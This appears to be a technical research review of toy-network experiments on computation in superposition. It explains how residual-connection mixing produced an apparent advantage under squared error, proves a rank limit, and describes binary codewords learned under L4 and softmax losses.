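The network has 100 inputs. Each is nonzero with probability p = 0.01, and nonzero values are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix assigns each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network multiplies each vector by its input's value and adds up the results.

The resulting 1,000 numbers pass through the 50 neurons, and a residual connection also carries them past the neurons unchanged. The network adds the neurons' output to the unchanged numbers, then takes the dot product of this sum with input i's direction to get output i. Training changes only the weights into and out of the neurons.

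The target for output i is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and the loss is the mean squared error. The residual connection appears to supply xᵢ, leaving only ReLU(xᵢ) for the neurons to compute.

The naive solution, which ignores 50 of the 100 features, has a loss of 1/12 (0.0833) per active feature. Bhagat and colleagues report that the trained network reached about 0.06.

The trained network also treated all 100 inputs about equally. When one input was 1 and the rest were 0, Braun and colleagues found an output of about 1.6, compared with a target of 2. The residual connection supplied 1 of this, so the neurons supplied about 0.6 where the ReLU would give 1. In the naive solution, the neurons would supply 1 for half the inputs and 0 for the others. Braun and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because scaling up the readout would have corrected this output but raised the overall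 loss.

They suspected that the solution depended less on having few active inputs than computation in superposition should, but their experiments were inconclusive, so they used a separate name, "compressed computation".

### How the residual connection changed the target

If the 100 directions were perpendicular, the residual connection would pass exactly xᵢ to output i. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular. Their dot products are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so a little of every input leaks into every other output.

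Write E for the matrix that holds the 100 directions as its columns. The residual connection then delivers EᵀE x. Bhagat and colleagues write EᵀE as I − M, where I is the identity matrix and M, the mixing matrix, has zeros on its diagonal and small random numbers elsewhere. The neurons have to supply the rest of the target:

x + ReLU(x) − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx

Suppose the directions of inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03. When x₁ = 1 and every other input is 0, the residual connection puts 0.03 on output 2, which should be 0. The neurons have to add −0.03 to cancel it, and also cancel whatever the residual connection puts on each of the other 98 outputs.

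Each correction is tiny, but leaving all 99 errors uncorrected adds about 0.1 to the squared error when the active input is 1, or 0.033 on average over the input's possible values. The naive solution makes no corrections, so its loss on this network's actual task would be about 0.117 instead of 0.0833. Bhagat and colleagues note that 0.0833 holds only without mixing, and that they didn't calculate an adjusted baseline.

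The mixing therefore makes the task harder for the naive solution, but the trained network still got below the lower figure. A reader of their post called it counterintuitive that cleaning up the mixing should make the problem easier.

### Training with and without the mixing matrix

To find out what the mixing did, Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with an ordinary one-hidden-layer network, y = W₂ReLU(W₁x), and trained it directly on the target ReLU(x) + Mx. This reproduced the original results when M matched the residual connection, and they could then change M freely.

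With M = 0, the network had to compute 100 clean ReLUs, and it no longer beat the naive loss on inputs with few active features. Filling M with random numbers brought the advantage back. A random symmetric matrix, in which input i affects output j exactly as much as input j affects output i, matched the original almost perfectly.

They also varied σ, the standard deviation of the random mixing entries. As σ rose from zero, the loss fell almost linearly at first, kept falling until σ was about 0.03, then rose again. If the network's advantage came from computing ReLUs in superposition, one would hardly expect larger errors in the training targets to reduce the loss.

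The original claim could still be defended if good shared weights for the clean task exist and the mixing only helps gradient descent find them. In that case, a network trained with mixing should keep its advantage when the mixing is removed. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean targets. The loss jumped to the naive level or above as soon as they switched.

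Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later repeated the clean experiment with squared error, p = 0.02 and ten random initializations, before they changed the loss function. They measured how unevenly the error was spread over the 100 features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is exactly 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same nonzero error, and they found 0.999. Heimersheim took part in all three studies, so this is a second implementation but not a fully independent check.

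### What the neurons had learned

The weights were also related to the mixing matrix, M. Each neuron reads from one direction in the 100-dimensional input space and writes to one direction in the 100-dimensional output space. Bhagat and colleagues compared these directions with the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only scales or reverses. Nearly all the neurons' directions lay in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. When they multiplied the two weight matrices, leaving out the ReLU, the product preserved about 50 directions and strongly weakened the rest. Its entries were also positively correlated with those of M.

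They then tried to build the solution without any training. The trained input weights were mostly non-negative, so they used semi-non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones and allows no negative entries in one of them. They took the non-negative factor as the input weights and the other factor as the readout. (The paper describes factorizing M, while the online version also mentions M plus the identity.)

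The resulting network beat the naive loss for a range of σ, and its loss fell and rose much as the trained network's did. But its range was narrower, its loss was higher and its weights were less sparse. Bhagat and colleagues say they didn't fully reverse-engineer the trained network, and in their paper's title they claim only that it is "probably" not computation in superposition.

### Why squared error cannot favour sharing here

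The experiments show that training on clean targets doesn't beat the naive solution. A short argument, new to this report, shows that beating it this way is impossible when only one input is active.

There are m input vectors that have a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and a network's outputs for them form the columns of an m × m matrix. If the network has no biases, every column is a weighted sum of the same d vectors, the readout weights of its d neurons, so the matrix has rank at most d. If the network computed every ReLU correctly, the matrix would be the identity.

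By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-d approximation to a matrix has a total squared error equal to the sum of the squares of the singular values it leaves out. All m singular values of the identity are 1, so the error is at least m − d. The naive solution reaches this minimum, since it has no error on d of the inputs and an error of 1 on each of the other m − d.

For 100 features and 50 neurons, that is 50. Without biases, doubling a positive input doubles the output, so the same limit applies to inputs of any size. An active input is positive half the time, and the average square of a positive value is 1/3, so averaging over all values gives back the baseline:

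(50/100) × (1/2) × (1/3) = 1/12

A solution in which two features share a neuron can have the same loss as the naive one, which computes one feature perfectly and ignores the other. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and feeds both outputs with weight ½. When only x₁ is 1, both outputs are ½ instead of 1 and 0, so each squared error is ¼. The errors are the same when only x₂ is 1, for a total of 1 over the two inputs. The naive solution also has a total error of 1, all from the feature it ignores.

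The tie holds for any non-negative input weights that have rank d, the maximum for d neurons. With the best readout, the table of outputs is a projection onto d dimensions, and its squared error is exactly m − d. Codes that spread each feature over many neurons therefore have the same error as dedicated neurons.

#### Earlier versions of the argument

A reader commenting on the 2025 post had compared the squared error of storing features along random directions with that of storing d features exactly. In this report's notation, the reader's formulas for the error per feature are mp/(m + d) for random directions and p(1 − p)(m − d)/m for exact storage. The reader concluded that the better choice changes at p = 0.2. That seems to be an algebra mistake, because the second formula is smaller for every positive p. But the reader also observed that random directions give the same squared error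 as assigning each feature to a random single neuron, which is close to the point about ties.

In July 2026, Linda and a co-author, Phil, went further in a post called *MSE loss does not generate superposition*. They found that when one feature is active, the best shared codes for three features in two dimensions and for four features in three dimensions have the same squared error as codes without superposition. They conjectured that this holds for every code that uses all the available dimensions, but had no proof they trusted. The projection argument proves the conjecture for one active feature.

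They also trained small linear networks to store up to five features in two dimensions. Under squared error, the learned directions varied from run to run with no clear pattern, as expected if the loss doesn't favor any particular directions. Linda had first noticed the problem when training a network to hold many small circuits in one layer. With noise added to the inputs, training gave each circuit close to the minimum number of neurons, with no sign of a compromise that kept the circuits in superposition.

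#### Biases and several active inputs

Biases and a second active input both break the exact tie. In the example with the shared neuron, if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.5, the neuron gives 0.5 instead of 1, an error that would not occur with a dedicated neuron. If both inputs are positive, sharing does better than ignoring one of them. With p = 0.02, these effects leave the shared pair about 0.25% ahead of the naive solution. The harmful case occurs more often in codes where each feature shares neurons with many others.

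The general limit on linear readouts, which also applied to universal-AND, shows that no network of this kind can improve much on the naive solution, with or without biases. The m targets are independent and each has variance p/6 − p²/16, so a network with d neurons has an error of at least (m − d)(p/6 − p²/16). The naive solution's error is (m − d)p/6. The largest possible improvement is therefore a fraction 3p/8 of the naive loss, which is 0.375 per cent at p = 0.01 and 0.75 per cent at p = 0.02.

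For clean ReLUs at p = 0.01, no 50-neuron network with a linear readout can achieve a loss below about 0.083, so a loss of 0.06 had to come from something else.

The argument depends on the linear readout. An output ReLU can remove negative interference after the readout, which is why the absolute-value networks of 2022 could benefit from sharing under squared error. The argument also fails if the loss isn't a squared error, or if it weights some inputs' errors more than others', as in the training on universal-AND.

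### How mixing lowers the limit

With mixing, the neurons no longer have to approximate the identity. For a positive unit input, the correct output is the corresponding column of I + M. For a negative one, the ReLU is zero, so the correct output is the corresponding column of −M.

The mixing matrix in the original network is symmetric, so one can consider its eigenvectors separately. Leaving out a direction with eigenvalue λ adds (1 + λ)² to the loss over positive inputs and λ² over negative ones. Without mixing, λ is 0 and each omitted direction adds 1 to the loss. With mixing, omitting a direction with λ = 0.3 adds 1.78, while omitting one with λ = −0.3 adds only 0.58. The network can keep 50 directions, so it does best by keeping those with the largest eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues saw exactly this pattern in the trained weights.

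The standard formula for the eigenvalues of large random matrices then gives an estimate of the lowest possible loss. It depends on how many dimensions the inputs' random directions have:

| Dimensions | Typical overlap between directions | Lowest possible loss per active feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | about 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | about 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 0.071 |
| No mixing | 0 | 0.083 |

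With 1,000 dimensions, the limit is close to the trained network's 0.06. The same calculation predicts that the neurons should supply an average of 0.63 of each ReLU, and Braun and colleagues measured about 0.6. These are estimates, and a real ReLU layer may be unable to reach the limit exactly. Still, they explain the low loss and the even treatment of all 100 features without assuming any gain from superposition on the clean task.

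They also help explain why the factorized weights fell short. If no input weight is negative, a single negative input leaves every neuron at zero, so the network can't correct any of the mixing that input causes. This constraint alone raises the limit from about 0.057 to about 0.065, although the trained weights were only mostly non-negative.

The table casts doubt on the 2025 post's claim that the mixing in the original network was close to the most helpful amount by coincidence. Bhagat and colleagues thought Braun and colleagues had chosen 1,000 dimensions for unrelated reasons. But Braun and colleagues write that they chose 1,000 because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, whereas smaller numbers caused more interference and worse performance. They had unknowingly selected a size at which mixing helps. Testing 10,000 dimensions would have hinted at the problem, since cleaner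 directions should have improved a real superposition solution but would have brought this one closer to the naive loss.

### A different solution for many active inputs

When features were active more often, training found another way to beat 0.0833. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks at many values of p and tested each one at other values. Below about p = 0.05, training produced the solution that treats all features alike. Above about p = 0.2, half the features got one neuron each, and the networks barely responded to the others.

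The second kind of network still beat the naive solution, because it added an offset to the outputs it otherwise ignored. ReLU(x) is never negative, so a constant guess slightly above zero is better than zero. These networks had no biases, but small positive weights from all the neurons to the ignored outputs acted like one, because the sum of the neurons' activations is fairly steady when many features are active. Bhagat and colleagues built this solution by hand, and it matched or beat the trained networks. At p = 0.1 or below, no offset helped, because too few neurons were active for a steady sum.

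With a true bias, this solution would reach the general limit exactly. Computing half the clean ReLUs and outputting the average for each of the rest is therefore an optimal solution at every p under squared error with a linear readout. At p = 1, the best constant reduces the loss on an ignored feature by 37.5 per cent, from 1/6 to 5/48.

The two solutions also explain why Braun and colleagues suspected that sparsity mattered little. They had tested each network only at the value of p used to train it. Each kind of solution beats the baseline in its own range of p, so together they looked like a single solution that worked almost everywhere. The network trained on few active inputs did noticeably worse when tested outside its own range.

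### What was wrong with the experiment

At low p on the clean task, gradient descent reached a loss that no network of this type could improve by even 1 per cent. On the task with mixing, it found a much less obvious solution and came close to the estimated limit. A better optimizer, more training or a luckier initialization would not have produced a clear case of computation in superposition, because computing in superposition could hardly have lowered the loss.

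The original network did spread its response to each input over several neurons, and for a single active input its output did look like a weakened ReLU. Bhagat and colleagues removed only the reason for thinking that this arrangement computes the 100 ReLUs better than dedicated neurons would. The same doubt applies to a version that Braun and colleagues made with 25 neurons in each of two layers. It has the same residual connection and adds the two layers' outputs, so the limit for 50 neurons still holds.

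In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, introduced a successor to the original method and tested it on the same trained network. The new method split the input weights into 100 parts, one for each input, but treated the readout as a single block of rank 50. The earlier method had split the readout into about 100 parts as well, which the new paper attributes to a badly chosen setting. A single block fits the rank argument, since all 100 outputs have to share the same 50 dimensions. A footnote refers readers to Bhagat and colleagues for how the network may work, but the paper still describes the network as benefiting from using several neurons for each function.

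Another reader of the 2025 post argued that computation in superposition is unlikely to emerge from training that scores many continuous outputs by squared error, because such computation does many things at low precision and mainly keeps the worst errors small. The reader suggested using more discrete targets, a computation with several dependent steps, or a loss that penalizes outlying errors more heavily. A year later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried such a loss on the same 50 neurons.

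## Binary codes found by training under other losses, 2026

Fifty neurons with a linear readout could gain almost nothing under squared error by sharing the work of computing 100 ReLUs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept that task but trained on the mean fourth power of the error (L4), as suggested by Lucius Bushnaq, one of the designers of the original network. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson trained a network to identify which of its inputs were active, using a loss that compares probabilities. Training produced a binary code in both cases, in which each feature switches on its own small set of neurons.

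### One hundred ReLUs under L4 loss

The L4 network has 50 hidden ReLU neurons without biases, and each of its 100 inputs is active with probability p = 0.02, so two are active on average. It omits the residual connection that Bhagat and colleagues identified as the source of the unintended mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it for 100,000 steps with 8,192 random examples per step, and repeated the training from ten random initializations.

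With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the error's standard deviation across features was 0.028 to 0.046 times its mean, compared with 0.999 for the naive solution that L2 produced. This ratio varied by at most 0.003 between initializations, so spreading the error evenly didn't depend on which one was used.

Similar error on every feature isn't enough to show superposition, because a network that always outputs zero also treats every feature alike, as did the 2025 network whose advantage came from mixing. The size of the loss is stronger evidence. The naive solution's L4 loss is about 28 times that of the trained network, and adding a constant offset to the ignored outputs only reduces this to about 26 times. Because L4 loss uses fourth powers, a loss 28 times as high corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as large.

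Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that a random network's loss is about 56 times the trained network's. That is twice the naive loss, and the same as the loss of a network that always outputs zero. We therefore can't tell from it how well random hidden weights would do with a trained readout. On the universal-AND task, that comparison made the trained hidden layer look less impressive.

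### How the trained network works

Most of the weights from the inputs to the neurons are close to −0.02, and the rest are close to 0.34. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Codewords contain five to seven neurons, with an average of 5.5, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

Suppose feature 1's codeword is neurons 1 to 6 and feature 2's is neurons 6 to 11. If x₁ = 1 and every other input is zero, neurons 1 to 6 each have a value of about 0.34. The others receive −0.02, which the ReLU turns into zero. If each output is the average of the neurons in its feature's codeword, output 2 is about a sixth of output 1, because only one of feature 2's six neurons is on. If x₁ = −1 instead, neurons 1 to 6 are zero and the others are only 0.02, so all the outputs are close to zero, as they should be.

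The trained readout is slightly more refined than an average and closely matches a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. Given the 50 neuron values, the pseudoinverse returns the smallest input, measured by its sum of squares, that would produce them if the layer had no ReLU. The trained readout and the pseudoinverse have a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 would mean they were identical up to scale. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained readout with the pseudoinverse, the L4 loss rose by 15 per cent. Since the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse puts most of a feature's readout weight on the neurons in that feature's codeword.

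To check that the codeword identifies the feature, they took the values that feature i produces on its codeword's neurons, placed them on the neurons of feature j's codeword, and looked for the largest output. It was output j for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. This shows that the readout depends on which neurons are on, and hardly on their exact values. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the large weights are all similar, so the transplanted values are much like the ones feature j would have produced. It also involves only one feature at a time and doesn't check whether the largest output's value is accurate.

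When a single positive input is active, its output is only about 0.81 times the correct value, with almost no variation between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain the shortfall as a compromise, because a larger readout would also increase the interference in the other 99 outputs.

### Why fourth powers favour sharing

The estimate in this subsection is this report's own, and it starts from the earlier example of two features that share one neuron, where a single active input of 1 leaves both outputs wrong by ½. The L2 loss is then ½, the same as the naive solution's average. Under L4 the naive solution's average loss is still ½, but the loss from sharing falls to 1/16 + 1/16 = ⅛, so even this crude form of sharing has a quarter of the naive solution's loss.

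Codewords spread the error more thinly. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- One input is active, with a value of 1.
- No weight into the neurons is negative, and the weights have rank 50, the maximum for 50 neurons.
- The readout is c times the pseudoinverse of those weights.
- All features share the 50 dimensions evenly.
- The interference in the other outputs follows a bell curve centred on zero.

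When c = 1, the outputs for the 100 possible inputs form a 100 × 100 projection matrix. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* uses two properties of such matrices. The diagonal entries add up to the number of dimensions, here 50, so if the features share the dimensions equally, each feature's own output is ½. The squares of the entries in each row add up to that row's diagonal entry, also ½. The feature's own output contributes (½)² = ¼ to this sum, which leaves ¼ for the squares of the other 99 outputs, so their root-mean-square size is about 0.05.

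For a bell curve, the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance. The fourth powers of the interference therefore add up to about 99 × 3 × (0.25/99)², or 0.0019. Restoring the readout scale c gives

error per feature ≈ (1 − c/2)⁴ + 0.0019c⁴

The first term is the shortfall in the active output, and the second is the interference in the others. The minimum is about 0.013, at c ≈ 1.52, compared with 0.5 for the naive solution. The same calculation works for other exponents:

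| Exponent | Error per feature, shared | Error per feature, naive | Best slope of the active output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The tie at an exponent of 2 disappears at any higher exponent, which fits the finding that 2.5 was enough to produce an even solution.

For L4, the estimate puts the naive loss at about 37 times the shared loss, while the measured ratio is 28. Part of the difference comes from assuming that only one input is active. At p = 0.02, interference from several positive inputs often adds up. Including this raises the estimated shared loss by about half and lowers the ratio to about 25. The estimate still leaves out active negative inputs. The predicted slope of about 0.75 is a little below the measured 0.81.

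The measured slope also helps to settle whether training under L2 got stuck or the shared solution is worse under that loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot only the error in a feature's own output when that feature is positive. Their plots seem to suggest that training got stuck, because the L4 network has a much lower squared error than the naive solution, but they leave out the interference that the feature causes in other outputs.

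*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves a lower limit on this interference for any linear readout. With 100 features, 50 neurons and a slope of 0.81, the squared interference from a single active input of 1 must add up to at least 0.66 on average. The shortfall in the active output adds another 0.04, for a total of about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for the naive solution. For single active inputs, the L4 solution is therefore nearly 40 per cent worse than the naive one under L2, so gradient descent on the L2 loss does not favour it.

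The estimate doesn't explain why the codewords are short. With one active input, any non-negative code that shares the dimensions evenly has the same squared interference, even if each feature uses half the neurons. Codeword length matters when a second active input is negative, because that input subtracts from every neuron the two features share, and the ReLU cuts off whatever falls below zero. Two trained codewords share only about half a neuron on average, so a second feature usually disturbs little of the first one's codeword. If every feature used 25 of the 50 neurons, a second feature would disturb about half of it.

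### Comparing trained codes with hand-built ones

To test their explanation, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network from its list of codewords and three numbers, a, b and c. They set every large weight to a and every small weight to b, and used c times the pseudoinverse as the readout. The trained network has 10,000 separate weights, but the rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times as high. The three numbers give only two free parameters, because multiplying a and b by the same positive factor divides the pseudoinverse by that factor and leaves the outputs unchanged.

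They then replaced the trained codewords with hand-built ones. In random codes, each feature gets a random set of neurons. In balanced codes, which they call biregular, every codeword also has the same number of neurons, and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

For some codes, they reduced the overlaps between codewords by trying 800,000 random swaps per code. If feature 1 uses neuron A and feature 2 uses neuron B, a swap gives B to feature 1 and A to feature 2. They kept a swap if it didn't increase the sum of the squared overlaps. A swap changes neither the length of a codeword nor the number of codewords that use a neuron, so a balanced code stays balanced.

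The table shows the L4 losses relative to the trained network. The hand-built codes have five neurons per codeword.

| Codewords and input weights | Readout | L4 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random code, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Balanced code, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random code with overlaps minimised, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
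| Balanced code with overlaps minimised, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two weight values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, every weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two weight values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained weights | Scaled pseudoinverse, substituted after training | 1.15 |
| Weights trained together with the readout below | Scaled pseudoinverse throughout training | 1.05 |
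| Trained weights | Trained freely | 1.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a sparse code at all. The random code has about one-fifteenth of the naive loss, and its errors are typically about 17 per cent larger than the trained network's. Balancing the code and reducing its overlaps removes most of the remaining difference. The particular codewords found in training don't seem to matter, because the best hand-built code does as well as they do when both use only two weight values.

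A simple count, which is not in the paper, may explain why five neurons per codeword works well. Five neurons form ten pairs, so 100 codewords contain 1,000 pairs. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, which is enough for every codeword to use different ones. No two codewords would then share more than one neuron. With six neurons per codeword, 100 codewords contain 1,500 pairs, so some codewords must share at least two neurons. The trained average of 5.5 is close to this limit, but that doesn't prove that the limit determined it.

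Nobody has fully explained the last 12 or 13 per cent of the loss. Part of it comes from variation among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights (a correlation of about −0.82), as one would expect if training reduced the influence of overloaded neurons. This tendency accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted every weight separately in a balanced code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the weights still varied almost as much, so something else must affect them.

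The rest comes from small differences between the trained readout and the pseudoinverse. A network that used a pseudoinverse readout throughout training reached 1.05 rather than 1.15, so most of the 15 per cent arises because the other weights had adapted to a different readout.

The hand-built networks show that the description is nearly sufficient, but they don't show how close training came to the lowest possible L4 loss. No hand-built network in the study had a lower L4 loss than the trained one, and the study gives no lower bound on that loss.

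### Inputs in other directions, and a larger network

In the original 2025 network, each input had a random direction in 1,000 dimensions instead of its own coordinate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim restored these directions but still left out the residual connection, and training found the same solution. The codeword lengths and the two typical weights were unchanged, and the swap test succeeded for 99.9 per cent of pairs. They also read the outputs with an exact inverse of the random directions, which removes the slight leakage between them, and the loss changed by less than 1 per cent. Leakage, which explained the 2025 result, is therefore unlikely to explain this one.

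With only 50 dimensions for the 100 inputs, the inputs were themselves in superposition. The error was still fairly even across features, but the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean rose from 0.03 to 0.20.

In the largest test, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and 500 input dimensions, the ratio was 0.06, which rules out a solution that computes half the features and ignores the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only this ratio and didn't look for codewords or repeat the swap test. They call the result an indication of superposition, not a confirmation. Without a comparison of losses, an even error could also mean that the network computes every feature equally badly. The test also keeps two features per neuron, so it doesn't show whether larger networks can compute more features per neuron, as theory predicts.

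### What a Bloom filter is

Gibson's network was instead trained to identify which of its inputs were active, regardless of their strength. Only a few inputs were active at a time, and their strengths varied. Gibson compares the network's solution to a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions, which turn an item into seemingly random numbers, assign each item a few positions in the row. Adding an item sets its positions to 1. An item is treated as being in the set if all its positions are 1.

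Suppose there are eight positions and the set contains "cat" and "dog":

| Item | Positions | Already set to 1 | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 4, 6 | All | Yes | Yes |
| dog | 2, 4, 7 | All | Yes | Yes |
| owl | 2, 5, 6 | 2 and 6 | No | Yes |
| fox | 1, 2, 7 | All | Yes | No |

"Fox" is a false positive, because "cat" and "dog" together happen to cover all its positions. False negatives can't occur, since adding an item always sets all its positions to 1. According to *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a paper that looks for Bloom filters inside language models, these filters are widely used, from spell checkers to network routers, because they never give false negatives and take up little space.

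In the standard analysis, s of m possible items are in the set, and the chance of any false positive among the others should be at most δ. The best design sets about half the bits to 1 and gives each item about log₂(m/δ) positions. The filter then needs about 1.44s log₂(m/δ) bits. For ten items out of 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance of a false positive, that is about 290 bits, with 20 positions per item. Halving the chance of a false positive adds only 14 bits, whereas halving the typical error in the dense circuit for universal-AND took four times as many neurons.

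### The network that learned one

Gibson's inputs stand for tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In each example, a fixed number of tokens are active, with random positive strengths. The network has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. It must assign equal probability to the active tokens and zero to the others.

The network has one hidden layer and a residual connection. A linear readout gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the target.

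Gibson constructs a solution by hand before describing the trained weights. Each token gets a random set of positions, as in a Bloom filter, and the input is the sum of the active tokens' sets, each multiplied by its token's strength. The value at a position therefore depends on how many active tokens use it and how strong they are. The hidden layer and the residual connection reduce every positive value to the same level. They can do this with x − ReLU(x − t), where t is a small threshold, since this equals t for every x above t and leaves 0 unchanged. The result shows which positions at least one active token uses. The readout for each token then adds the values at that token's positions, and only tokens whose positions are all in use get the highest score.

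Training led to a similar arrangement. The weights into the hidden layer again fell into two groups, which gave every token an apparently random binary codeword. The readout weights also fell into two groups, in a pattern that matched the codewords exactly. In the example that Gibson plots, values at the positions in use varied widely before the hidden layer but fell within a narrow range after it.

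The network's mistakes are more convincing evidence. On most random sets of tokens, it divided nearly all the probability almost equally among the active ones. In a small, clearly separate group of cases, an extra token received about the same probability as the active ones. In the case Gibson shows, the active tokens covered the extra token's entire codeword, just as "cat" and "dog" covered "fox". Tokens with all but one of their neurons covered received much smaller probabilities, which were similar to one another. In one series of random sets, Gibson found that every token above a chosen probability had a fully covered codeword. It is not obvious why a network that stored tokens in ordinary overlapping directions would make errors of this kind.

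The network also worked with a different number of active tokens than it was trained on. Gibson describes the training number as a soft limit, beyond which the active codewords would cover too many positions.

This loss suits such a code because the softmax makes small differences in score harmless. Suppose ten of 10,000 tokens are active and every other token's score is at least 20 lower. The other tokens then share at most about two millionths of the probability, however their scores vary. A false positive also adds little loss. If an eleventh token takes an equal share, the loss for that example is ln(11/10), or about 0.095. So the code needs to avoid frequent collisions, but it doesn't have to keep interference small on every input. Under squared error with a linear readout, every small error would add to the loss.

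Overlap between the codewords of two active tokens makes a false positive less likely here, because together they cover fewer neurons. Overlap does harm only when an active token shares neurons with an inactive one.

Gibson acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete. The trained network's positive weights vary in size, whereas the hand-built version uses a single value. He explains that false positives are rare because missing even one neuron lowers a token's score considerably. But his analysis predicts less equal probabilities for the active tokens than the trained network produces. He also derives the favourable growth in width from the hand-built version rather than measuring it by training networks of many sizes.

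Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that Gibson's trained network, like theirs, outperforms designed alternatives. Gibson's post compares the trained network's weights and mistakes with those of the hand-built version, but doesn't report a test of which performs better. The L4 study therefore provides much better evidence about how trained and designed codes compare.

### How closely the codes match the 2024 theory

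Both networks give each input a small set of neurons that overlaps with other inputs' sets, much as Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their network looks like an empirical instance of that construction's codes, although they call the match only suggestive because the tasks differ. The comparison seems fair for the codes themselves, but it overstates how similar the computation is.

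The sparse construction uses biases to keep a neuron at zero until two of its inputs are on. The L4 network has no biases, so a single positive input activates a codeword, and the readout uses the whole codeword instead of only the neurons that a pair shares. When all the active inputs are positive, the neurons mostly add them up, which isn't enough to compute an AND. The ReLU mainly separates positive inputs from negative ones. Training thus found the theorists' way of distributing features over neurons, but not their way of combining them, which it didn't require.

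The L4 network also gives no way to distinguish the input channels of Hänni and colleagues from the output channels of Adler and Shavit. Each output depends on only one input, and the two kinds of channel are equivalent for the ReLU of a single input.

Gibson's network is closer to another part of the theory, the error-correction layers that Hänni and colleagues use in deep networks. Its hidden layer reduces varied values to two levels, much as those layers round their values. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether training deeper versions of their own network would produce anything like these layers. Gibson's result suggests that training can find the rounding step when the task requires the network to discard differences in strength, but his network has only one hidden layer and no errors from earlier computation to correct.

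The trained L4 code is also spread more evenly across neurons than a random one. If each feature's neurons were chosen at random, the number of codewords per neuron would have a standard deviation of about three and typically range from about 5 to 18 across the 50 neurons. In the trained network it ranges from 10 to 12. Random codes are convenient for proofs about very large networks, where the differences between neurons average out. Those differences don't average out with only 50 neurons. The theorem's formula for the connection probability also fails at this size, giving about 3 when a probability can't exceed 1. In the trained network, each feature has large weights to about 11 per cent of the neurons.

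The guarantees also differ. The one-layer theorem limits the error on every allowed input, while training the L4 network minimises only an average loss, and its output is off by about 0.19 even when a single input of 1 is active. Gibson's code usually gives nearly correct answers but occasionally includes a wrong token. This is closer to the theorem for deep boolean circuits, which also allows failures on a negligible share of inputs. Shi and colleagues treat the compressed-ReLU experiments as examples of training under particular objectives, and consider it unresolved which tasks and training conditions lead to such codes in general.

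## How width, feature count and sparsity change the trained codes, 2026

The L4 network that learned binary codewords had 50 neurons and 100 features, and a single network can't show how the code depends on size or sparsity. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó repeated the experiment at widths from 50 to 400, varying the number of features per neuron and the level of sparsity. They compared the trained codes with a mathematical limit on interference and with untrained random codes.

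### The task and the 400 networks

The task is again to compute the ReLU of every input, using one hidden layer, a linear readout and no residual connection. Training lasted 50,000 steps with either L2 or L4 loss.

| Widths | Features per neuron | p | Average active inputs | Networks of each kind at each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 1, 2, 4 | 20 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.01 | 8 | 10 |
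| 100, 200 | 4 | 0.01 | 4, 8 | 10 |
| 50, 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 2, 8 | 10 |

The three kinds are L2-trained, L4-trained and untrained, but the last row has no untrained networks. Another 90 networks, all at widths up to 200, test the effect of training only the readout. Of the 400 networks in total, 250 are fully trained, 120 are untrained, and 30 have a trained readout on random input weights.

The wider networks also have more active inputs (fourth column), because p stays at 0.01 while the number of features grows with the width.

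The paper is a preprint that covers a single family of tasks, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. Its appendix lists eight earlier claims that Borobia and colleagues withdrew or corrected, including some about the effects of width and sparsity.

### The floor on interference

Each feature's direction is the list of its input weights to the d neurons. Borobia and colleagues treat these directions as the code and ask how well a linear readout could recover boolean features from the neurons' values before the ReLU. Their two main measures therefore describe how the network stores its features rather than how accurately it computes the ReLUs.

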